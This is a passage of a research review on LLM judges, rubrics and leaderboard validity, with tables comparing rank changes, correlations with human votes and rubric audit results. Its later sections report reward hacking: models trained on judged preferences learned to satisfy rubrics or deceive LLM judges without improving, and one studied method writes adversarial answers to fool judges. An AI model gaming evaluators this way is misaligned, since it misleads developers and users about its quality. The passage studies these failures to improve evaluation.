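Changing the judge model had the largest effect, altering 4.1% of verdicts on average, compared with 2.5% for the prompt's level of detail and 2.0% for the amount of reasoning. The researchers didn't repeat any judgments under identical conditions, so they can't show how much of the 2.5% was noise. The fall in leniency is unlikely to be noise, because it occurred with nine of the ten judges.

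### Comparing the rubric with the judge and the baseline

Three of these studies report enough about ranks to allow a rough comparison. Kendall's τ, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without ties, the share of pairs that change order is therefore

$$\frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the Arena-Hard 2.0 baseline, with the rubric unchanged. They also had the judge compare every pair of models directly and used the resulting ranking as a reference. The table's baseline figures are from their results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

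| What changed | Models ranked | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same judge ran again (Ayyagari, Arena-Hard) | 10 | 1–5%, on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced by Sonnet 4.6 as judge (Ayyagari) | 10 | About 11% |
| Judge replaced by a less closely related model (Ayyagari) | 10 | About 7–29% |
| One baseline instead of direct comparisons (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | 22 | 2–9% |
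| 1% rounding clause instead of no allowance (Pall) | 12 | 18% |

The rows can't be used to rank the causes, because closely matched models change places more easily and Pall's models were very close. Five of them had identical scores without the rounding allowance. The low end of the 7–29% range, for Gemini and Haiku, is not far above what rerunning Sonnet 4.5 produced. On AlpacaEval, changing the judge reordered only 2% to 7% of pairs. Ayyagari warns that a length limit cut off some Arena-Hard answers, which may have exaggerated the disagreement there.

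The baseline matters because it determines which questions can separate the candidates. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 questions, so those questions were little help in ranking the others against it. With o3 as the baseline, 21 of the 231 pairs of models came out in a different order from the reference ranking. The number fell to 5 with Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, and 6 with o3-mini, Arena-Hard's current baseline for hard questions.

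Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the rankings with human votes. Switching from the worst baseline to the best raised τ by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The gap between the best and worst judges was 0.18 when the judges compared all pairs. The researchers conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge, or more. However, they tested 22 baselines and only five judges, and a larger set tends to have a wider range.

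Of these experiments, the Arena-Hard test by Feuer and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. In that test, the baseline and the judge's template mattered more than any other part of the benchmark. They ran it because they doubted that Arena-Hard's published 95% intervals, which can reach 4 points for models near the middle of the scale, captured the real uncertainty.

Unlike that result, Yorke's comparison of prompts concerns scores rather than ranks, but it helps to show which part of a template may matter most. With everything else unchanged, switching to label-only output lowered the score by 3.72 points on average, while switching to the accuracy-first criteria lowered it by 0.30. A large template effect could therefore come mostly from the judging procedure rather than the criteria.

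The choice of questions also limits how precisely any of these leaderboards can rank models with similar scores. Ayyagari estimated this by repeatedly drawing random samples from the Arena-Hard questions and checking whether each model stayed ahead of the one below it. Even with the judge's random variation averaged out, 5 to 7 of the 9 neighbouring pairs kept their order in fewer than 95% of the samples. Including the variation of a single run brought at most one more pair below 95%.

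More questions would help, but many are uninformative if the baseline is poorly chosen. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a reliable test of a 55–45 advantage between two models needs 617 questions on which the models' results against the baseline differ. Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750 questions in total. It would need about 1,010 with o3-mini as the baseline, since the results differ on about 61% of questions, and about 1,370 with o3, since they differ on only 45%.

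Comparing two rubrics on the same answers avoids part of this problem, because both rankings use the same questions. If two models change places by more than reruns can explain, the new rubric reordered them on that set. It is much less certain that they would also change places on other questions, especially if they are next to each other in the ranking.

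## What would make one rubric better than another

A new rubric can put models in a different order, but the new order isn't necessarily better. To call one rubric better than another, a designer needs a standard outside both. Most benchmark designers use human votes, and their argument has three steps:

1. The votes of people who compare chat answers are the right target for a ranking.
2. A judge is valid if its ranking matches the ranking from those votes.
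3. If the judge is valid, the rubric in its prompt is sound.

### How closely judged rankings match human ones

In 2024, Feuer and colleagues compared the results of eight leading models on Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard and two large collections of tests with answer keys (LiveBench and HELM).

| Leaderboards compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
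| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Arena-Hard matched the human votes better than it matched either set of tests, but eight models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. By the usual formula, the 95% interval is about 0.25 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.81, and −0.42 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.40.

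*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) repeated the comparison with 23 models and Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking from April 2025. The rank correlation was 0.905 for Arena-Hard and 0.746 for AlpacaEval's length-adjusted scores. Every alignment benchmark it checked matched Chatbot Arena less closely than when the benchmark was released, probably because newer models are harder to tell apart.

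Even the correlation of 0.905 is less impressive than it looks, because the 23 models ranged from 10th to 119th place on Chatbot Arena, and almost any sensible test can separate models that far apart. Among the ten highest-placed models, the published scores give a correlation of only 0.34. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, came third of those ten on Arena-Hard and ninth on Chatbot Arena. Ten models again give a rough estimate, but people choosing a model usually care most about how the top models rank.

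### Whether votes are the right target

The best argument for votes is that there is often no other ground truth for quality on open-ended tasks. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, gives writing, dialogue and planning as examples of tasks without a single correct answer. An expert couldn't correct someone for finding a friendly explanation easier to read than a formal one. Chat assistants also exist to serve their users, who would have little use for a ranking that ignored what they like.

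But voters can miss major factual errors, as the paid workers in Wu and Aji's experiment did, and the people a harmful answer puts at risk don't get to vote on it.

Human votes may also depend heavily on appearance. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting to predict the human votes in MT-Bench. Their program chose the winner in 67.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge could therefore agree with about two thirds of the votes without understanding either answer. This doesn't prove that the voters were superficial, because longer answers may also have been better.

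Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena is not a gold standard, because its data collection is opaque and may be biased. They used it for lack of a better alternative. User votes are a good target for tone and readability, but a weaker one for accuracy and a poor one for safety.

### What a matching ranking can hide

A judge can match human scores in one sense and miss them in another. Suppose three answers deserve 4, 6 and 8, and a judge gives them 7, 8 and 9. The correlation is a perfect 1, though every score is too high. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges, and 36 of them had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 reached the top tier when the researchers also measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

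$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of verdicts on which two raters agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance. In LEXRUBRIC, the Chinese legal benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that the judge and human experts agreed on 79.36% of criteria, with a κ of 0.589. Those figures imply that the judge and experts would agree on about half the criteria by chance.

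If the leaderboard has a minimum score for safety, lenient scoring could pass models that should fail, even if it leaves their order unchanged.

Another way to test validity is to change the quality that the judge is supposed to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* did this for scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. Some edits, such as changes to formatting or word order, kept the claim's meaning the same. Others made the claim stronger, for example by turning "may help" into "helps" or extending a result to a wider population. Three people checked which edits made a claim go beyond its evidence.

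Seven LLM judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits on average, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. When an edit removed "may" or a similar hedge, they changed their verdicts 21.0% of the time. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the edits that mattered. Most of these judges are small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. But a judge like these could look dependable in every rerun and still miss most exaggerated claims.

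### Why agreement doesn't identify a good rubric

A ranking can match human votes without any rubric. Liu and colleagues also tested IFEval, a set of 541 requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.919 with Chatbot Arena's, slightly higher than Arena-Hard's. When they used GPT-4o and a simpler prompt to judge answers to the Arena-Hard questions, the correlation was 0.911. These methods use different criteria, or none, yet match the votes about equally well, so the match can't show which criteria are best.

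Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *PReMISE*. They treat a rubric and the judge that uses it as a single measuring instrument, because changing the rubric changes the judge's measurements. They focus on policy rubrics, which apply to many requests, rather than question-specific ones. Their example of a poor instrument is a judge with a vague rubric that rewards helpful, factual and clear answers. This judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days.

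Their audit covers four properties:

- Structure: three language models vote on whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, avoids contradictions, has a clear scope and gives the judge something concrete to check in the answer.
- Reliability: the researchers measure whether different judges agree, whether reruns produce the same winner and whether a paraphrased rubric produces similar scores.
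- Preference fit: they measure how often a judge with the rubric picks the answer that the preference data favour. They also check how many criteria apply to a typical request and how many of them measure different things.
- Robustness: they test whether an answer can get a high score while violating the purpose of a criterion.

For the robustness test, a language model writes 500 answers per criterion that try to earn a high score without deserving it. A second model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring answer is an exploit. The result is the verified fool rate:

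$$\text{VFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge 7\}\,v_i$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *sᵢ* is the judge's score out of ten for answer *i*, and *vᵢ* is 1 if the second model finds an exploit and 0 otherwise.

Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from six methods, including their own, on four sets of preference data. In the table, an α of 1 means the judges agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than by chance.

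| Source of the rubric | Criteria, on average | Agreement between judges (α) | Winners that change on a rerun | Fool rate | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 2.8 | 0.558 | 37.8% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 0.513 | 25.9% | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 0.358 | 34.6% | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 4.0 | 0.582 | 28.1% | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20.0 | 0.319 | 13.9% | 29.7% | 68.7% |
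| PReMISE, first version | 20.0 | 0.531 | 26.3% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, rewritten for robustness | 18.0 | 0.519 | 27.4% | 36.0% | 64.9% |
| PReMISE, selected for preference fit | 20.0 | 0.499 | 24.1% | 43.2% | 68.6% |

The five older methods are within 1.2 points of each other at predicting preferences, but their fool rates range from 29.7% to 51.7%. Comparing these rubrics only by their agreement with votes would miss that difference. No method did best on every measure. Auto-Rubric's verdicts, for example, changed least between reruns, but it had the lowest agreement between judges.

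The last two rows show the effects of two repairs. To make the rubric harder to fool, the researchers rewrote its criteria, for example by capping the score of any answer with a certain fault. This lowered the fool rate by about ten points but hardly changed the share of preferences predicted. To improve preference fit, they kept only the criteria on which preferred answers usually scored higher. This raised the share predicted by 3.6 points but lowered the fool rate by only 3.2.

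The fool rates are rough estimates. When people checked a sample of the exploits that the second model had identified, they confirmed 72.7%. If that share holds for the rest, the first version's rate would be about 34%, not 46.4%. A stronger attacker could also find exploits that this one missed. The preference labels are imperfect too, because one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, contains an AI model's preferences instead of people's.

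### Whether the judge responds to the criterion

A well-written rubric does little good if the judge fails to apply it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* used classifiers to predict, from the rubric text alone, whether the judge had marked a criterion as met. Clinicians had written most of the criteria for medical conversations. The classifiers scored above 0.5 on standard measures, and sometimes above 0.8.

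Because some criteria are easier to meet than others, the researchers ran two further tests with the same judge, Qwen2.5-7B. In the first, another model wrote one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge gave the two answers opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, the researchers kept the answer the same but reversed the criterion. The verdict changed for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

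These figures probably overstate the problem. An answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose", so the judge would be right to reject it twice. A small model wrote the opposing answers and criteria, and may have written some of them badly. The judge was also a small model, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest judges of 2026. The tests are still worth copying, because they can catch a judge that ignores the rubric even when its final ranking looks reasonable.

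### Other standards for a good rubric

Experts are a better standard than ordinary voters when answers can be wrong in ways that most people miss. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark on proposing hypotheses, compared an LLM judge's ranking of 16 models with rankings from 1,500 expert comparisons. Kendall's τ was 0.97 in financial analysis but 0.53 in biomedical science. Assuming no ties, the judge and the experts ordered about 2 of the 120 pairs of models differently in finance and about 28 in biomedicine. They had the same top three in both fields, so most of the disagreement was about lower-ranked models. Agreement with experts in one field evidently isn't enough to validate a judge for another.

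LLM judges can also agree with each other more than they agree with experts. In LEXRUBRIC, three other LLM judges put at least 98.69% of model pairs in the same order as the main judge, while the legal experts averaged 90%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts ranked six models on 50 questions and the LLM judges ranked all 18 models on the whole benchmark. But agreement among LLM judges is weak evidence that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes.

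Objective tests don't require deciding whose opinion counts. Feuer and colleagues assembled 19 tests with answer keys to measure world knowledge, instruction-following and safety. If a rubric is meant to reward accuracy, models that do well on its accuracy criterion should also tend to do well on factual tests. But such tests can't show whether a poem is moving or an explanation is clear, and a model can give a fact correctly on a test yet leave it out of an answer where it matters.

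A third standard is how faithfully a rubric follows a written policy. Suppose a health service requires its assistant to refer every question about children's doses to a pharmacist. Many users would vote for an answer that simply gave the dose, so a rubric that follows the policy would rightly agree less with their votes. Roy and colleagues don't intend their method for minimum safety requirements or other rules that should override preferences. For these rules, a designer needs examples that the policy's owners have labelled.

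A rubric can be good for one deployment and poor for another. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall score in LEXRUBRIC, at 75.21%, but scored only 42.55% on ethics and safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came sixth overall but first on ethics and safety, with 72.74%. A law firm whose lawyers check every draft might reasonably choose Kimi, while a public advice service might choose Claude. The firm could test its rubric by checking whether higher-ranked models produce drafts that need fewer corrections.

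These standards can conflict, and none is right for every leaderboard. A claim that one rubric is better than another is therefore incomplete without a stated purpose and standard.

### What happens when models train on judged preferences

Developers use LLM judges to train models as well as to rank them, so a rubric's weaknesses can end up in the models. Feuer and colleagues took models that had learned from three sets of example conversations and trained each further on preferences, using UltraFeedback, so that it learned to favour the better-rated answer in a pair.

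| Training | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| Tulu, then preferences | 12.4 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |
| Magpie, then preferences | 40.8 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| UltraChat, then preferences | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 |

After preference training, the Magpie model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled and its safety score rose by 5 points, but its world-knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. The changes in instruction-following are all within the margin of error.

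Tulu does better than Magpie on all three objective measures, both before and after preference training, yet Magpie leads by 28.4 points on Arena-Hard after that training. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would choose the model that scores lower on knowledge and instruction following. Magpie's answers may still be more useful in ways that the tests don't measure.

A task with known answers removes that doubt. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma-3-12B was trained on school mathematics problems with its own approval as the reward, and it judged answers without an answer key. In three of five training runs, the share of answers it approved rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share of correct answers didn't change significantly. The share of wrong answers it approved rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%.

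An incomplete rubric can mislead even a strong judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on a medical rubric. LLM judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but comparable judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. The paper concludes that the trained model learned to satisfy the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. Both results come from LLM judges, so experts or patients would still need to confirm which model gave better advice.

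The same problem can affect a public leaderboard. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to write answers that deceived LLM judges. It won about 90% of its comparisons with the baseline on Arena-Hard's creative-writing questions, which ranked it above much stronger models. A good rubric therefore has to keep separating better answers from worse ones after developers have trained models to score well on it.

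### What a leaderboard should publish

Leaderboard users have different purposes, so they need enough information to judge the rubric by their own standards. At a minimum, they need the full text of the judge's prompt and a dated record of every change. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that edits to a rubric can pass validation and still shift a judge's preferences in other domains.

The leaderboard should also publish the weights and the rule for combining scores, since changing either can reverse the order of two models. If the judge returns only an overall verdict, there are no stated weights, so the leaderboard should note this and publish an estimate of the effective weights.

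Readers who want to apply their own weights also need the criterion scores, which LEXRUBRIC publishes for its six dimensions. LEXRUBRIC also reports confidence intervals for the differences between models. Kimi K2.6 led Qwen3.6-Max-Preview by 0.09 points, with an interval from −1.06 to 1.25, so the order of the top two could easily be due to the choice of questions.

Ranking the models again with the same answers and judge but a different rubric would show which positions depend on the designer's priorities. For a general chat leaderboard, the obvious alternative is a rubric with a safety criterion. Repeat runs with the original rubric are also needed to separate the effect of changing the rubric from noise. An entry might then read "4th overall, 3rd to 6th in repeat runs, 9th with the safety criterion".

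A leaderboard that cites agreement with human votes as evidence for its judge should also report how well a simple rule based on length or formatting predicts the same votes. A judge that agrees with 70% of votes is unimpressive if the simple rule agrees with 67%. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* recommends this comparison, along with tests of how the judge responds to harmless and meaningful edits.

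Keeping a rubric secret can make it harder for developers to train models to exploit its wording, but the protection is limited. Roy and colleagues found that their own detailed criteria were initially easier to exploit than some vaguer ones, because they gave the attacker a precise target. However, the Llama model that did so well on Arena-Hard had trained with a different judge and prompt, and its method still worked. Keeping some test questions private and having people read a sample of the top models' answers would probably help more than hiding the rubric.

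Publishing all this would also be affordable. Liu and colleagues estimated in 2025 that judging one model on Arena-Hard cost about $20. At that price, three runs with each of two rubrics would cost about $120 per model.
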